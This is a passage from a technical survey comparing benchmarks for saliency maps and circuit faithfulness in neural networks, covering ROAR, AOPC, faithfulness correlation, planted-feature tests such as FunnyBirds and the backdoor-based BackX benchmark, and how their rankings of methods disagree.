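|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, GPT-2, names | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Distance, Qwen-2.5, names | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| Distance, Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| Recovery of planted circuits | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.44 |

The counterfactual version beat the average version on distance in all 11 combinations of model and task. But the benchmark also overwrites activations with counterfactual ones, so the method and the test share an assumption. On the planted circuits, where the score is based on a known answer, the counterfactual version came last of the three. This suggests that part of its lead comes from its similarity to the benchmark, but the planted networks are small and partly artificial, so the result doesn't show that averages are better in general.

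The two summaries can also disagree. On the names task with Qwen-2.5, the counterfactual version had a slightly better distance than the average version but a much worse performance ratio (0.26 against 0.71). In the competition, one team's method had especially good distances, while another's had the best performance ratios. This resembles the problem with signed scores in ROAR. A method gets a high performance ratio by finding the connections that push towards the right answer, but to get a small distance it must also find the ones that push against it.

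### Rankings of circuits in 2026

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, measured how often a faithfulness score prefers the worse of two circuits of equal size. They made some circuits by swapping parts in and out of published ones and took others from four search algorithms. The better circuit, by their definition, is the one that more often gives the same answer as the full model on new prompts. (For one task, completing a date range with a later year, they counted correct answers instead.) These are the percentages of pairs that the score put in the wrong order:

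| Circuits | Resampling | Average | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited, names task | 6.1 | 24.7 | 19.5 |
| Edited, later-year task | 4.4 | 6.2 | 53.4 |
| From search algorithms, four tasks | 18.0 | 27.6 | 41.2 |

With zeros, the score did no better than chance on the later-year task. However, Geng and colleagues used resampling to decide which circuit was better, so the comparison favours resampling. The 53.4% shows that zeros and resampling disagree, which a supporter of zeros could blame on resampling. That doesn't explain the 18.0% in the first column, where the score and the standard both use resampling. Many of those errors made little difference, though. For the edited circuits in the published tasks, the median loss from following the score was one percentage point under resampling and 14 under zeros.

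They attribute the errors to altered activations outside the circuit. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the original activations outside the circuits. This corrected the order in 96 pairs, and in 60 of those, restoring about 5% of the candidate locations was enough. They tried up to 50 combinations of locations per pair and confirmed the successful ones on new prompts. They tested only misranked pairs, so the experiment can't show how often restoring activations would reverse a correct ranking.

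The choice of replacement value matters less in some experiments. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) switched off the circuits and left the rest of the model running. For circuits of whole components, zeros and averages caused highly correlated drops in accuracy, and the main conclusions held under both. How much of the model researchers overwrite may explain the difference. In *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which overwrites everything outside a circuit, switching to averages left two circuits for completing Python documentation at zero accuracy, while a circuit for the same task in another model still reached 92%. The paper describes its results as consistent with sensitivity growing as more connections are overwritten. Deleting more pixels had a similar effect on image networks.

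Li and Subramani found a larger disagreement between two methods of finding circuits. For the same task, the two methods' circuits shared only 23% of their combined components on average. Circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks shared 56%, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did.

All of these tests use small models or simple tasks. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) proposes a competition on the reasoning of frontier models, on the grounds that MIB and similar benchmarks are too controlled to show much about those models.

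Redundancy is also a problem inside language models. When researchers switch off an attention head, other heads can take over its work, so both the first head and its backups look unimportant. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests how well different rankings find the backup heads for the names task in GPT-2 Small, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Switching off one head at a time scored 0.60 when the head's output was replaced with zeros, 0.75 with averages and 0.69 with resampled values. A ranking based on switching off heads together scored between 0.94 and 0.97 with every replacement. Like Recursive ROAR, this method looks for what the model uses after its main source has been removed, and here that also made the scores depend much less on the replacement.

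## How far do other benchmarks agree on which method is best?

ROAR is one of many tests of saliency methods, and most of the others never retrain the model. If tests with different flaws ranked the methods in the same order, the flaws would matter less, since they would be unlikely to produce the same wrong order. Several studies since 2019 have checked for such agreement on photographs, documents, medical images and tables of data. Some groups of scores agree, but the ranking of methods usually changes with the network, the dataset or the settings of the test.

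### Two scores that leave the model unchanged

In 2015, Samek and colleagues measured the average drop in the class score as pixels are deleted, now called the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). The average includes the intact image and every deletion step. A higher AOPC is better when the pixels ranked most important are deleted first, and worse when the least important are deleted first.

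Faithfulness correlation uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order. Whoever runs the test draws many random sets S of features, all of the same size. For each set they add up the map's scores aᵢ, replace the features in the set and record how far the output drops. If f(x) is the model's output for the predicted class on input x, the result is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two numbers over all the sets:

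FC = corr( Σ aᵢ over i in S , f(x) − f(x with S replaced) )

A simpler version, which many papers just call "faithfulness", replaces one feature at a time.

Suppose a model has four features, and deleting each one lowers the output by 10, 9, 1 and 0 respectively, regardless of which others are deleted. Map 1 puts the features in the right order but exaggerates the top one. Map 2 swaps the scores of the top two and is otherwise accurate.

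| | Map 1 | Map 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for the four features | 100, 3, 2, 1 | 9, 10, 1, 0 |
| AOPC, most important first | 13.8 | 13.6 |
| Faithfulness correlation over all pairs of features | 0.65 | 0.99 |

Map 1 scores higher on AOPC, but map 2 scores higher on faithfulness correlation. The example contains no noise, so more data would not make the two metrics agree.

### When an edge detector wins

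Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) were the first to state the problem clearly, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*. They trained one convolutional network on CIFAR-10, where it reached 86% accuracy, and compared four methods: the size of the gradient, gradient times input, DeepSHAP, and deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation. As a control they added an edge detector, which ignores the network. They scored the maps for all 10,000 test images by replacing up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels in each image, and tried both the average colour and random colours as replacements. They left out ROAR because it takes so much computation and can't score a single map.

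When the most important pixels were deleted first, gradient times input ranked first if the deleted pixels were replaced with the average colour, and DeepSHAP ranked first if they were replaced with random colours. When the least important pixels were deleted first, the ranking reversed. With both replacement values, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition scored best, DeepSHAP came third and gradient times input came last.

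The edge detector, a control that doesn't use the network, beat three of the four real methods, or all of them, depending on how one reads the near-tie at the top. Tomsett and colleagues found two reasons. First, an edge detector gives its lowest scores to large areas of even colour, and overwriting those with an average colour removes little information. Second, gradient times input and DeepSHAP give some pixels negative scores, which also distort ROAR, and those pixels are deleted first when deletion starts from the lowest score. Removing evidence against a class should raise the class probability, but the network was already more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, so the probability could barely rise on those. On the 1,600 images where its confidence was 80% or lower, both methods did better than random deletion.

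They also measured how consistently different images rank the methods, using Krippendorff's alpha. It compares the disagreement they observed, Dₒ, with the disagreement they would expect by chance, Dₑ:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

A value of 1 means that every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. People often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. These are the values with 100 pixels deleted for AOPC:

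| Score | Average colour, with edge detector | Average colour, without it | Random colours, with edge detector | Random colours, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, most important first | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| AOPC, least important first | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Faithfulness, one pixel at a time | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The highest value, 0.48, owes part of its size to the edge detector, which came near the bottom on most images in that order.

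The average ranking can be reliable even when alpha is low. Suppose method A beats method B on 55% of the images. The better method varies from image to image almost as much as it would by chance, and alpha is about 0.01. But over 10,000 images A wins about 5,500 times, which is ten standard deviations above an even split, so its lead isn't luck. The averages in this study had very narrow confidence intervals for the same reason. The low alpha matters to a doctor with one scan, who can't assume that the method with the best average produced the best map for that scan. The reversal between the two removal orders is a separate and more serious problem, because the averages were precise and still contradicted each other.

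Tomsett and colleagues tested one small network on one dataset, and they describe their results as an illustration that such scores can be unreliable, not as a general finding.

### Does a ranking carry over to other networks and datasets?

Other benchmarks mostly do not agree on which method is best. In *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2024) ran the deletion test with eight methods on six convolutional networks and four datasets (satellite photographs, Food-101, ImageNet and the scene dataset Places-365). They used both removal orders but did not pair every network with every dataset, which gave 26 test cases. They ranked the eight methods in each case and then computed rank correlations between cases, calling a correlation above 0.8 strong.

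| What differs between the two cases | Strong correlations |
|---|---|
| Network | 2 of 18 |
| Dataset | 5 of 18 |
| Removal order | 0 of 9 |

Layer-wise relevance propagation ranked last on ImageNet with an Inception-v4 network but did much better on the same images with ResNet-18 and VGG-19. Guided Backprop did very well on ImageNet with VGG-19 but ranked third from last on Food-101 with the same architecture.

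The threshold of 0.8 is strict for eight methods. If one method falls from first place to fifth and the others keep their order, the correlation drops to 0.76. Some of the remaining cases showed moderate agreement, between 0.6 and 0.8, so the table doesn't mean that the rankings were unrelated. But the difference between first place and fifth matters a lot to a developer choosing a method.

The rankings were much steadier within one training run. Duan and colleagues saved a ResNet-18 at four points during its training on the satellite photographs, and the final ranking was almost the same as the three earlier ones. If the rankings were mostly noise, they should have changed here too.

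They also repeated four of the 26 cases with ROAD, whose neighbour fill had made the two removal orders agree better on CIFAR-10. None of the six pairs of cases were strongly correlated. For four of the pairs this is a harsh test of ROAD, because the cases differed in both network and dataset, and Rong and colleagues had claimed only that the versions of the test would agree on a given network. But the other two pairs differed only in removal order, where ROAD should have helped.

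They propose combining all 26 rankings into one leaderboard. For each pair of methods, they take the share P of cases in which one beats the other, convert it to log(P/(1−P)), and solve for one score per method so that the differences between scores match these values. Gradient times input came first with 2.32, followed by Integrated Gradients with 2.07 and DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input, with 1.08. The other five scores were negative, from −0.05 for the plain gradient to −3.97 for Deconvolution, an older method related to Guided Backprop. If the logarithm is natural, these scores imply that gradient times input would beat the plain gradient in about 91% of cases, but Integrated Gradients in only about 56%.

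The leaderboard summarises the 26 cases fairly, but it has two limits. The eight scores add up to zero, so a positive score only means that a method did better than the others on the list, not that it beats a random ranking. Every case also uses the same kind of deletion on an unchanged network, so averaging can't remove a bias they all share. The top three methods all scale a feature's score by its distance from a baseline or reference, and Picard and colleagues proved that this kind of score is optimal for linear models when the test replaces features with the baseline. Duan and colleagues expect the distortions from deletion to cancel out as the cases become more varied, which seems optimistic for a distortion that favours the same methods each time.

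Gevaert and colleagues found the same dependence on the dataset when they compared two closely related methods. DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT's scores over many reference images, which takes much more computation. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP beat DeepLIFT on 60% to 80% of the images under most of their metrics. The extra computation did not help on the two datasets of small images. The methods were nearly even on CIFAR-10, and DeepLIFT won on most MNIST images under almost every metric.

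### Which scores agree with one another?

The same study compared the scores on 14 saliency methods and eight image datasets, with 256 correctly classified images from each dataset. Most of the scores correlated weakly with one another. The main exceptions were versions of the same score with different replacement values. On ImageNet, the correlations between versions using average-colour, blurred and random replacements ranged from 0.54 to 0.92. Gevaert and colleagues concluded that it is better to first decide which replacement value makes sense for the data than to test many. They also found strong correlations between the two removal orders and concluded that running one is enough.

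This appears to contradict the reversal on CIFAR-10 and the 0 out of 9 in the table above, but the studies measured agreement in different ways. Gevaert and colleagues took one saliency method at a time and asked whether the images with high values on one score also had high values on the other. This can be true even when the two scores rank the methods differently. In the CIFAR-10 study, DeepSHAP's AOPC values in the two removal orders had a correlation of 0.77 across images. But a high value is good in one order and bad in the other, so the images on which DeepSHAP looked best in one order tended to be those on which it looked worst in the other. A likely reason is that the model's confidence drops quickly on some images whichever pixels are removed. Someone choosing between methods needs to know whether the tests rank them alike, so the advice to run only one removal order is risky.

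Some pairs of tests contain the same information by construction. If both tests use the same replacement value, inserting pixels into a blank image, most important first, produces the same images as deleting pixels from the full image, least important first, but in reverse order. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) points out that researchers usually start the insertion test from a blurred image and fill deletions with zeros, so part of any difference between the two results comes from the different fills.

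Agreement was much better in *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 methods with 17 scores on eight document datasets and four transformer models. The models sort documents into types, label words on forms and receipts, or answer questions about a page. The study ranked the methods in each setting and correlated the rankings. AOPC, faithfulness correlation and three similar scores agreed strongly. Sensitivity-n, which also deletes random sets of features, agreed with them moderately, with correlations of roughly 0.5 to 0.65. Monotonicity and infidelity did not agree with any other score. Monotonicity is a yes-or-no test of whether the output changes steadily as features change in order of importance. The result was almost always "no", because one small wobble in the curve is enough to fail. Infidelity, which adds random noise to the input and checks whether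 the map predicts the change in output, gave nearly the same value to almost every method.

Part of the strong agreement comes from the set-up. All the deletion-based scores were computed by deleting the same units (whole words and square image patches) and filling in the same replacement values. One of the agreeing scores, the area between the two removal curves, is computed partly from the same curve as AOPC. By contrast, Gevaert and colleagues compared some scores based on deleting single pixels with others based on deleting whole image segments.

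Saifullah and colleagues also had to choose the replacement values. They deleted random parts of the input, tried each candidate and picked the one that reduced the model's accuracy least. They reasoned that every replacement removes the information, so any extra harm comes from the input looking unfamiliar. This holds only if the candidates all remove the same amount of information. Samek and colleagues, by contrast, had rejected blurring because the network could still recognise the scene.

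Occlusion, which here used a sliding window to overwrite several features at a time, was the most faithful method overall in this study. Some of its lead probably comes from working almost the same way as the tests, which used the same replacement values. Integrated Gradients and the model's raw attention weights were the other two leading methods, but they differed greatly on which features the model was using. On one set of scanned documents, up to 80% of the top tenth of features ranked by raw attention were in the page image, while most of those ranked by Integrated Gradients were in the text.

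### Turning an explanation into a predictor

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, tried a different kind of test on tabular data. If an explanation describes how a model uses its features, they reason, it should be possible to rebuild the model's predictions from it. They turn each explanation into one curve per feature, cⱼ, which gives that feature's effect at each value, and add the curves up:

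g(x) = c₀ + Σⱼ cⱼ(xⱼ)

For a model that predicts house prices, the explanation might start from 200, add 40 for a large floor area and subtract 10 for an old roof, which makes 230. The test compares such sums with the model's predictions on new data. Only the starting level is fitted, so the result depends on the explanation rather than on how well another model performs.

Selbæk and Hammer compared four explanation methods. SHAP (credit shares from game theory) and LIME (a simple model fitted around each prediction) score one prediction at a time, so they averaged those scores within ranges of each feature to get curves. Partial dependence plots and accumulated local effects produce curves directly. A partial dependence plot sets one feature to a value in every row of the data and averages the model's predictions. On 13 real datasets, SHAP's curves explained 80% of the variance in the model's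 predictions, accumulated local effects 71%, partial dependence 70% and LIME 54%.

They then ranked the four methods with this test and with five established scores, in 1,040 combinations of dataset, model and data split. They also checked each score on explanations they had deliberately damaged, either by adding increasing noise to the curves or by shuffling the curves' values. A good score should rank the intact explanation above the damaged one.

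| Score | Mean rank correlation with the predictor test | Intact explanation ranked above damaged ones | Intact ranked above shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.45 | 98% | 99.8% |
| Infidelity | 0.43 | 74% | 35% |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.04 | 96% | 96% |
| Sparseness | 0.01 | 35% | 29% |
| Complexity | 0.00 | 32% | 28% |
| Predictor test | – | 97% | 99.5% |

With four methods, the rank correlation is 0.4 when the first-place method drops to third and the second and third each move up one place. So a correlation of 0.45 is real agreement, but not enough to rely on for choosing the best method.

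Faithfulness correlation and the predictor test both detect a damaged explanation at least 97% of the time, but they agree only moderately on how to rank the four intact methods. Telling a good explanation from a damaged one appears to be much easier than ranking several reasonable ones, so success at the first task doesn't show that a benchmark can do the second. The same caution applies to the noise experiment behind F-Fidelity.

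The last three established scores did poorly because none of them measures whether the map is right. Max-sensitivity measures how much a map changes when the input changes slightly, and sparseness and complexity measure how far a map concentrates on a few features. Adding noise can even improve the sparseness and complexity scores, because it inflates some features at random. Infidelity had mixed results. It fails against shuffled curves, because shuffling keeps the sizes of the effects, and it was useless on documents, but on tabular data it agreed with the predictor test nearly as well as faithfulness correlation did. Selbæk and Hammer note that their check is biased because it damages curves, and their own test works on curves.

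### Noise or a different question?

Two scores can disagree because at least one of them is noisy or because they measure different things. More images or random draws will reduce the noise, but they won't remove disagreement caused by measuring different things.

Sensitivity-n scores are noisy on large images. The version Gevaert and colleagues used is the same calculation as faithfulness correlation, with 100 random sets of n pixels. An ImageNet photograph of the usual size has about 50,000 pixels, so 100 sets are a tiny sample of the possible ones. They calculated the score 100 times for each of 256 images and found large random variation on big images. The variation fell considerably when they deleted whole segments of the image instead of scattered pixels. One likely reason is that every scattered set thins out the whole picture evenly, so all the sets do about the same damage and there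 is little variation to correlate.

Noise also explains some of the apparent reversals in a study of breast scans. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared seven saliency methods on a transformer that sorts MRI scans into malignant, benign and no lesion. It was right 57% of the time. They deleted patches from 116 test scans in four ways: by painting them black, by painting them white, by using the lowest brightness in the scan, and by attention masking, which makes the transformer skip the patches entirely and needs no replacement value. These are the areas under the confidence curve for some of the methods, where lower is better:

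| Ranking used to delete patches | Black | Lowest brightness | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

(The last two are variants that combine gradients with attention weights or with the network's internal features.)

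Poolpol and colleagues conclude that rankings depend strongly on what replaces the removed patches, but the table clearly shows only that the replacement changes the size of the gaps between methods. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout swap places, but their confidence intervals overlap in every column, so the swaps may be due to chance. Grad-SAM and HiResCAM stay behind them throughout. With black patches, every method does about as well as a random ranking. The black was far darker than anything in the scans, so the model's confidence probably collapsed whichever patches were removed, much as ResNet-50's accuracy did in the original ROAR study.

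The same study compares Grad-CAM with the transformer's attention weights, although the two measure different things. Grad-CAM explains one class at a time, such as which parts of the scan point to "malignant", while attention weights show which parts the model attended to regardless of class. The test tracks the model's confidence in one class, so it favours Grad-CAM. Averaging Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes worsened its score under attention masking from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the random ranking and worse than the 0.407 of the last layer's attention weights. Grad-CAM is better for explaining why the model chose "malignant", but not necessarily for showing what it attends to overall.

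Which method is best can also depend on the data. Selbæk and Hammer proved that when a model's features are statistically independent, adding up partial dependence curves gives the best possible approximation of the model as a sum of separate effects, so another method can beat it in their test only by luck. SHAP did slightly worse than partial dependence on each of five artificial datasets with independent features, but better on 12 of the 13 real datasets, whose features depend on one another. Both results are valid, and averaging the two groups would hide why they differ.

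Even so, rankings often make the differences between methods look larger than they are. Saifullah and colleagues compared 13 methods and found that, on many scores, the gaps between methods several places apart were not statistically significant.

### What should a study report?

Tomsett and colleagues recommend using several scores, reporting both their averages and how much they vary between images, and checking how a test behaves under each plausible replacement value. They also suggest looking for ways to trick a test, as the edge detector did. Saifullah and colleagues similarly advise testing on several datasets and models before calling one method better than another.

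Gevaert and colleagues turned their advice into a procedure for developers with a particular network and dataset.

1. Pick a control, such as a random ranking or an edge detector.
2. Run many scores on a small sample of images, and keep those that rank the methods consistently and don't duplicate one another.
3. Compare every method with the control, using a statistical test that pairs the results image by image.
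4. Compare the few best methods with each other, count on how many images each one wins, and take the computation into account.

They tried it on ImageNet, with 64 images for the second step. Even after the procedure removed the noisy and redundant scores, the remaining ones disagreed about which method was best. Grad-CAM beat DeepSHAP on most of them but lost badly on two, one that deletes whole segments and another that counts how many pixels must be removed before the prediction changes. They suggest that the two maps may contain complementary information, and that a developer could settle for Grad-CAM because it takes less computation.

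Sarpong and Commey want researchers to state the assumptions behind the saliency method too, and propose a ten-item checklist for doing so. The assumptions include what it means for a feature to be absent, which baseline the scores refer to, and which altered inputs the method tries. A deletion test requires much the same choices, so a reader who has both sets of assumptions can see whether a method did well because it shares the test's assumptions.

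An agreed score becomes less useful as evidence once methods are designed to maximise it. Møller and colleagues train a network to produce the maps that score best on the insertion test, arguing that anyone who accepts the test as a measure of faithfulness should optimise it directly. As expected, the resulting maps score better on it than those from other methods. Møller and colleagues also report good results on other kinds of scores, which are more informative because the training did not target them.

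## Can tests with a planted right answer settle the ranking?

In the tests so far, researchers take an ordinary trained network and try to work out which features it uses. They can instead build the data or the network so that they know the important features in advance, then check whether a saliency method finds them. Shah and colleagues did this on a small scale with BlockMNIST, where they knew that the digit mattered and the patterned block did not. This approach works only if the network uses the planted feature.

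### Birds on sky, dogs on bamboo

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, pasted every bird in a dataset onto a photograph of the sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. A small network trained on these pictures could tell empty sky from empty bamboo 97% of the time, so it had learned the background as a cue. They then computed maps with 15 methods and compared them with two answer keys. One key spreads all the importance evenly over the background. The other weights the background by the map for the same scene without an animal. The score is structural similarity, which is about 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones:

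| Method | Even key | Weighted key |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Gradient times input | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Plain gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| VarGrad | 0.08 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.06 | 0.89 |

The two winners of the 2019 ROAR study took the bottom two places among 15 methods when scored against a key that marks the background evenly, but the top two against a key that weights the background using a saliency map. A likely reason is that their maps have a few bright spots on a dark field, so they look much more like the weighted key, which is also mostly dark. Because the weighted key depends on a saliency map, it can also reward a method for being consistent with itself. Knowing that the background matters doesn't tell us what a correct map of it should look like.

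Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, doubt even that. They found that a network trained on this dataset can reach high accuracy using the animal alone, the background alone, or both. The 97% result shows that the background is enough for the network, but not that the network ignores the animal, so a map that highlights the dog may be right. Cutting out the dog also leaves a dog-shaped hole, which is a form of mask leakage.

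### Scrambling the labels

Zhou and colleagues remove the network's alternatives by making the original evidence useless.

1. Take photographs of two bird species that are easy to confuse, such as the common tern and Forester's tern.
2. Keep each photograph's label with probability r and flip it otherwise. At r = 0.5 the labels are coin flips, and the bird carries no information about them.
3. Alter every photograph whose new label is positive. The alteration is a blurred border, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colour, a stripe of noise or a watermark.
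4. Train a network on the result.
5. If its accuracy is high, measure what share of the map's total score, ignoring signs, falls in the region where the alteration can appear.

A network that ignores the alteration has an expected accuracy of at most the larger of r and 1 − r. At r = 0.5, it has about a 0.3% chance of getting at least 60% of 200 test photographs right. Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks and kept the 70% that passed 95% accuracy. Those networks must have been using the alteration.

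Zhou and colleagues tested the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. They defined the right region as every place where the alteration could have been, because a network can use a missing watermark as evidence for the other class. This region covered 40% of the image on average, so a map of random scores would put 40% of its score there. SHAP did best, but it put only 69% there, while Zhou and colleagues expected nearly 100%. The methods often found a watermark that was present but did worse at showing that its absence mattered.

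Attention weights did poorly in a similar experiment with beer reviews, although they had done well in the Recursive ROAR study. Zhou and colleagues assigned the labels at random, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. The network was right more than 97% of the time, so it must have been using these words. They made up 7.9% of the text and received only 8.6% of the attention.

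The target of 100% is probably too strict for some alterations. Photographs differ in brightness, so a sensible way to detect a darkened centre is to compare it with the undarkened border. The border alone does not predict the label, but a good network could still use it, just as the model used the pure-noise feature in the earlier toy example. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places geometric shapes on busy *Where's Waldo?* backgrounds and counts any attribution on the background as an error, so its test has the same weakness. The watermark is a safer case because a network can recognise it without looking elsewhere.

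### A backdoor that controls the prediction

A backdoor is a hidden pattern, called a trigger, that makes a network give an answer the attacker has chosen. *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) presents BackX, a benchmark that uses a backdoor to test saliency methods.

1. Add a faint watermark to a tenth of the training images, relabel those images as one target class, and train the network on the mixture.
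2. Show the network a test image with the trigger, which it should now assign to the target class.
3. Compute an attribution map for that prediction.
4. Replace the pixels that the map ranks highest with the same pixels from the clean image.
5. Check how often the network still gives the target class, what share of the trigger's pixels the map found (trigger recall), and how far the scores of the target class and the true class return to their clean values.

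If the trigger covers 100 pixels and 70 of them are among the map's top 100, trigger recall is 70%. A perfect map would restore the clean image exactly.

The backdoor gave Yang and colleagues strong control over the network. On CIFAR-10, the backdoored network assigned 100% of the triggered images to the target class, compared with 0.8% for a normal network. Its accuracy on clean images fell only from 94.3% to 92.8%.

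They compared nine methods on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a German traffic sign dataset. Gradient methods did best on CIFAR-10. Methods that sum gradients along a path, such as Integrated Gradients, did best on the traffic signs and were more consistent across datasets. SmoothGrad and adversarial gradient integration, which starts its path from an image altered to fool the network, were the best at locating the trigger. Grad-CAM and FullGrad generally trailed on the visible trigger because their coarse maps can't mark individual pixels. Both had done well in later studies that used ROAR, which favours smooth maps.

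SmoothGrad may have risen partly because Yang and colleagues ranked its pixels by absolute score, whereas the 2019 study used signed scores. They tried both on BackX and chose absolute scores for the gradient methods because these did better. They chose in the same way whether each family of methods should explain raw class scores or probabilities. This gives every family a fair chance, but they made these choices on the same benchmark that then ranked the methods. They also left out SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, so their results don't show whether ROAR's main result holds.

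Objections about distribution shift and mask leakage apply less to BackX than to ROAR. Yang and colleagues argue that a partly restored image lies between a clean image and a triggered one, both of which resemble the training data, though they accept that a small shift remains. They also argue that mask leakage is negligible because the restored pixels come from the clean image and contain nothing about the target class. A simpler reason to expect less leakage is that BackX trains no new network on the restored images, so none can learn to predict the class from the mask's outline.

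### Birds with removable parts

Both designs work only if the network uses the planted feature. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) avoid this requirement in *FunnyBirds* by measuring what each network uses.

1. Render 50,000 training pictures and 500 test pictures of 50 made-up bird species. Each species is a unique combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings.
2. Remove random parts from half of the training pictures, and count every species that still fits as a correct answer. A bird without a beak is then a normal sight for the network.
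3. Train the network.
4. Remove one part at a time from each test bird, render the picture again and record how far the class score falls.
5. Add up the map's scores within each part and compare them with the measured falls.

Rendering the bird again leaves no grey patch or hole, so nobody has to choose a replacement value. Hesse and colleagues report three scores from 0 to 1. Completeness measures whether the map marks the parts the network needs and leaves out the ones it doesn't. Contrastivity measures whether the map shifts to the right parts when it explains a different species. Correctness is the rank correlation ρ between the map's part scores and the measured falls, rescaled as (1 + ρ)/2, so 0.5 means no relation. If a map ranks five parts correctly except for swapping the top two, ρ is 0.9 and correctness is 0.95.

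These are some of the results for two convolutional networks and a transformer (ViT-B/16). "Mean" is the average of the three scores:

| Method | VGG16, mean | ResNet-50, mean | ViT, mean | VGG16, correctness | ResNet-50, correctness | ViT, correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
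| RISE | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Gradient times input | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Relevance propagation for transformers | – | – | 0.86 | – | – | 0.74 |

Among methods that work on any network, Integrated Gradients was the best overall, but the top method changed with the network and the score. On correctness, the score closest to faithfulness, Grad-CAM did best on VGG16, Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50 and RISE on the transformer. The correctness scores were also low. The 0.59 on ResNet-50 corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.18, and the best value in the table, 0.79, to 0.58. Hesse and colleagues call correctness a weakness of every method they examined and doubt that a single score is enough to compare methods.

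Ignoring the sign of the scores lowered Integrated Gradients' mean on all three networks, mainly by reducing contrastivity (from 0.98 to 0.86 on ResNet-50). Ignoring signs had helped under ROAR. These results are consistent because the sign matters for telling species apart but not for finding every part that affects accuracy.

Removing parts one at a time can still understate the importance of redundant parts, such as a beak and a tail that each identify the species. Hesse and colleagues accept that their answer key treats each part separately, though the network may not. They reply that attribution maps involve the same simplification, because they give each feature its own score.

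In 2026, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, in *ConEx*, used the benchmark to support a new method that builds its map from named concepts such as "yellow beak". On ResNet-50 it beat five other methods on all three scores, with 0.78 for completeness, 0.64 for correctness and 0.92 for contrastivity. But they gave only their own method the benchmark's five parts as concepts. They also chose the five competitors by their results on insertion and deletion tests, and this excluded Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients scored 0.86, 0.59 and 0.98 in 2023, which beats ConEx on completeness, contrastivity and the mean of the three scores (0.81 against 0.78). The two studies may not be exactly comparable, since Grad-CAM's contrastivity was 0.78 in 2023 and 0.68 in 2026.

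### When nobody knows what to look for

Developers usually don't know which misleading cue a real network has picked up. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of a single class. They counted a network as relying on the cue if adding it to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class, and as sound if it moved fewer than 10%.

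They compared Guided Backprop with the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. The table shows how closely the maps of tagged images resembled an answer key that marks only the tag. The similarity should be high when the network relies on the tag and low when it doesn't:

| Images | Guided Backprop, network relies on tag | Other three, network relies on tag | Guided Backprop, network ignores tag | Other three, network ignores tag |
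|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.81 | 0.65–0.67 | 0.61 | 0.46–0.56 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.76 | 0.47–0.51 | 0.63 | 0.41–0.48 |
| Dogs | 0.88 | 0.71–0.79 | 0.81 | 0.73–0.77 |

Guided Backprop was the best at highlighting a tag that the network used, but it also tended to highlight a tag that the network ignored. This fits a result from the 2020 study, in which Guided Backprop's maps barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights in a network's upper layers. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, had also found that some methods are more prone than others to such false alarms.

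Subtracting the second similarity from the first roughly measures how well a map distinguishes the two kinds of network. By that measure, Guided Backprop still leads on the knee and dog images and is about level with Integrated Gradients on the hand images. But on the dog photographs, the difference is at most 0.07 for any method, so a developer could hardly tell from the maps which network was defective. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

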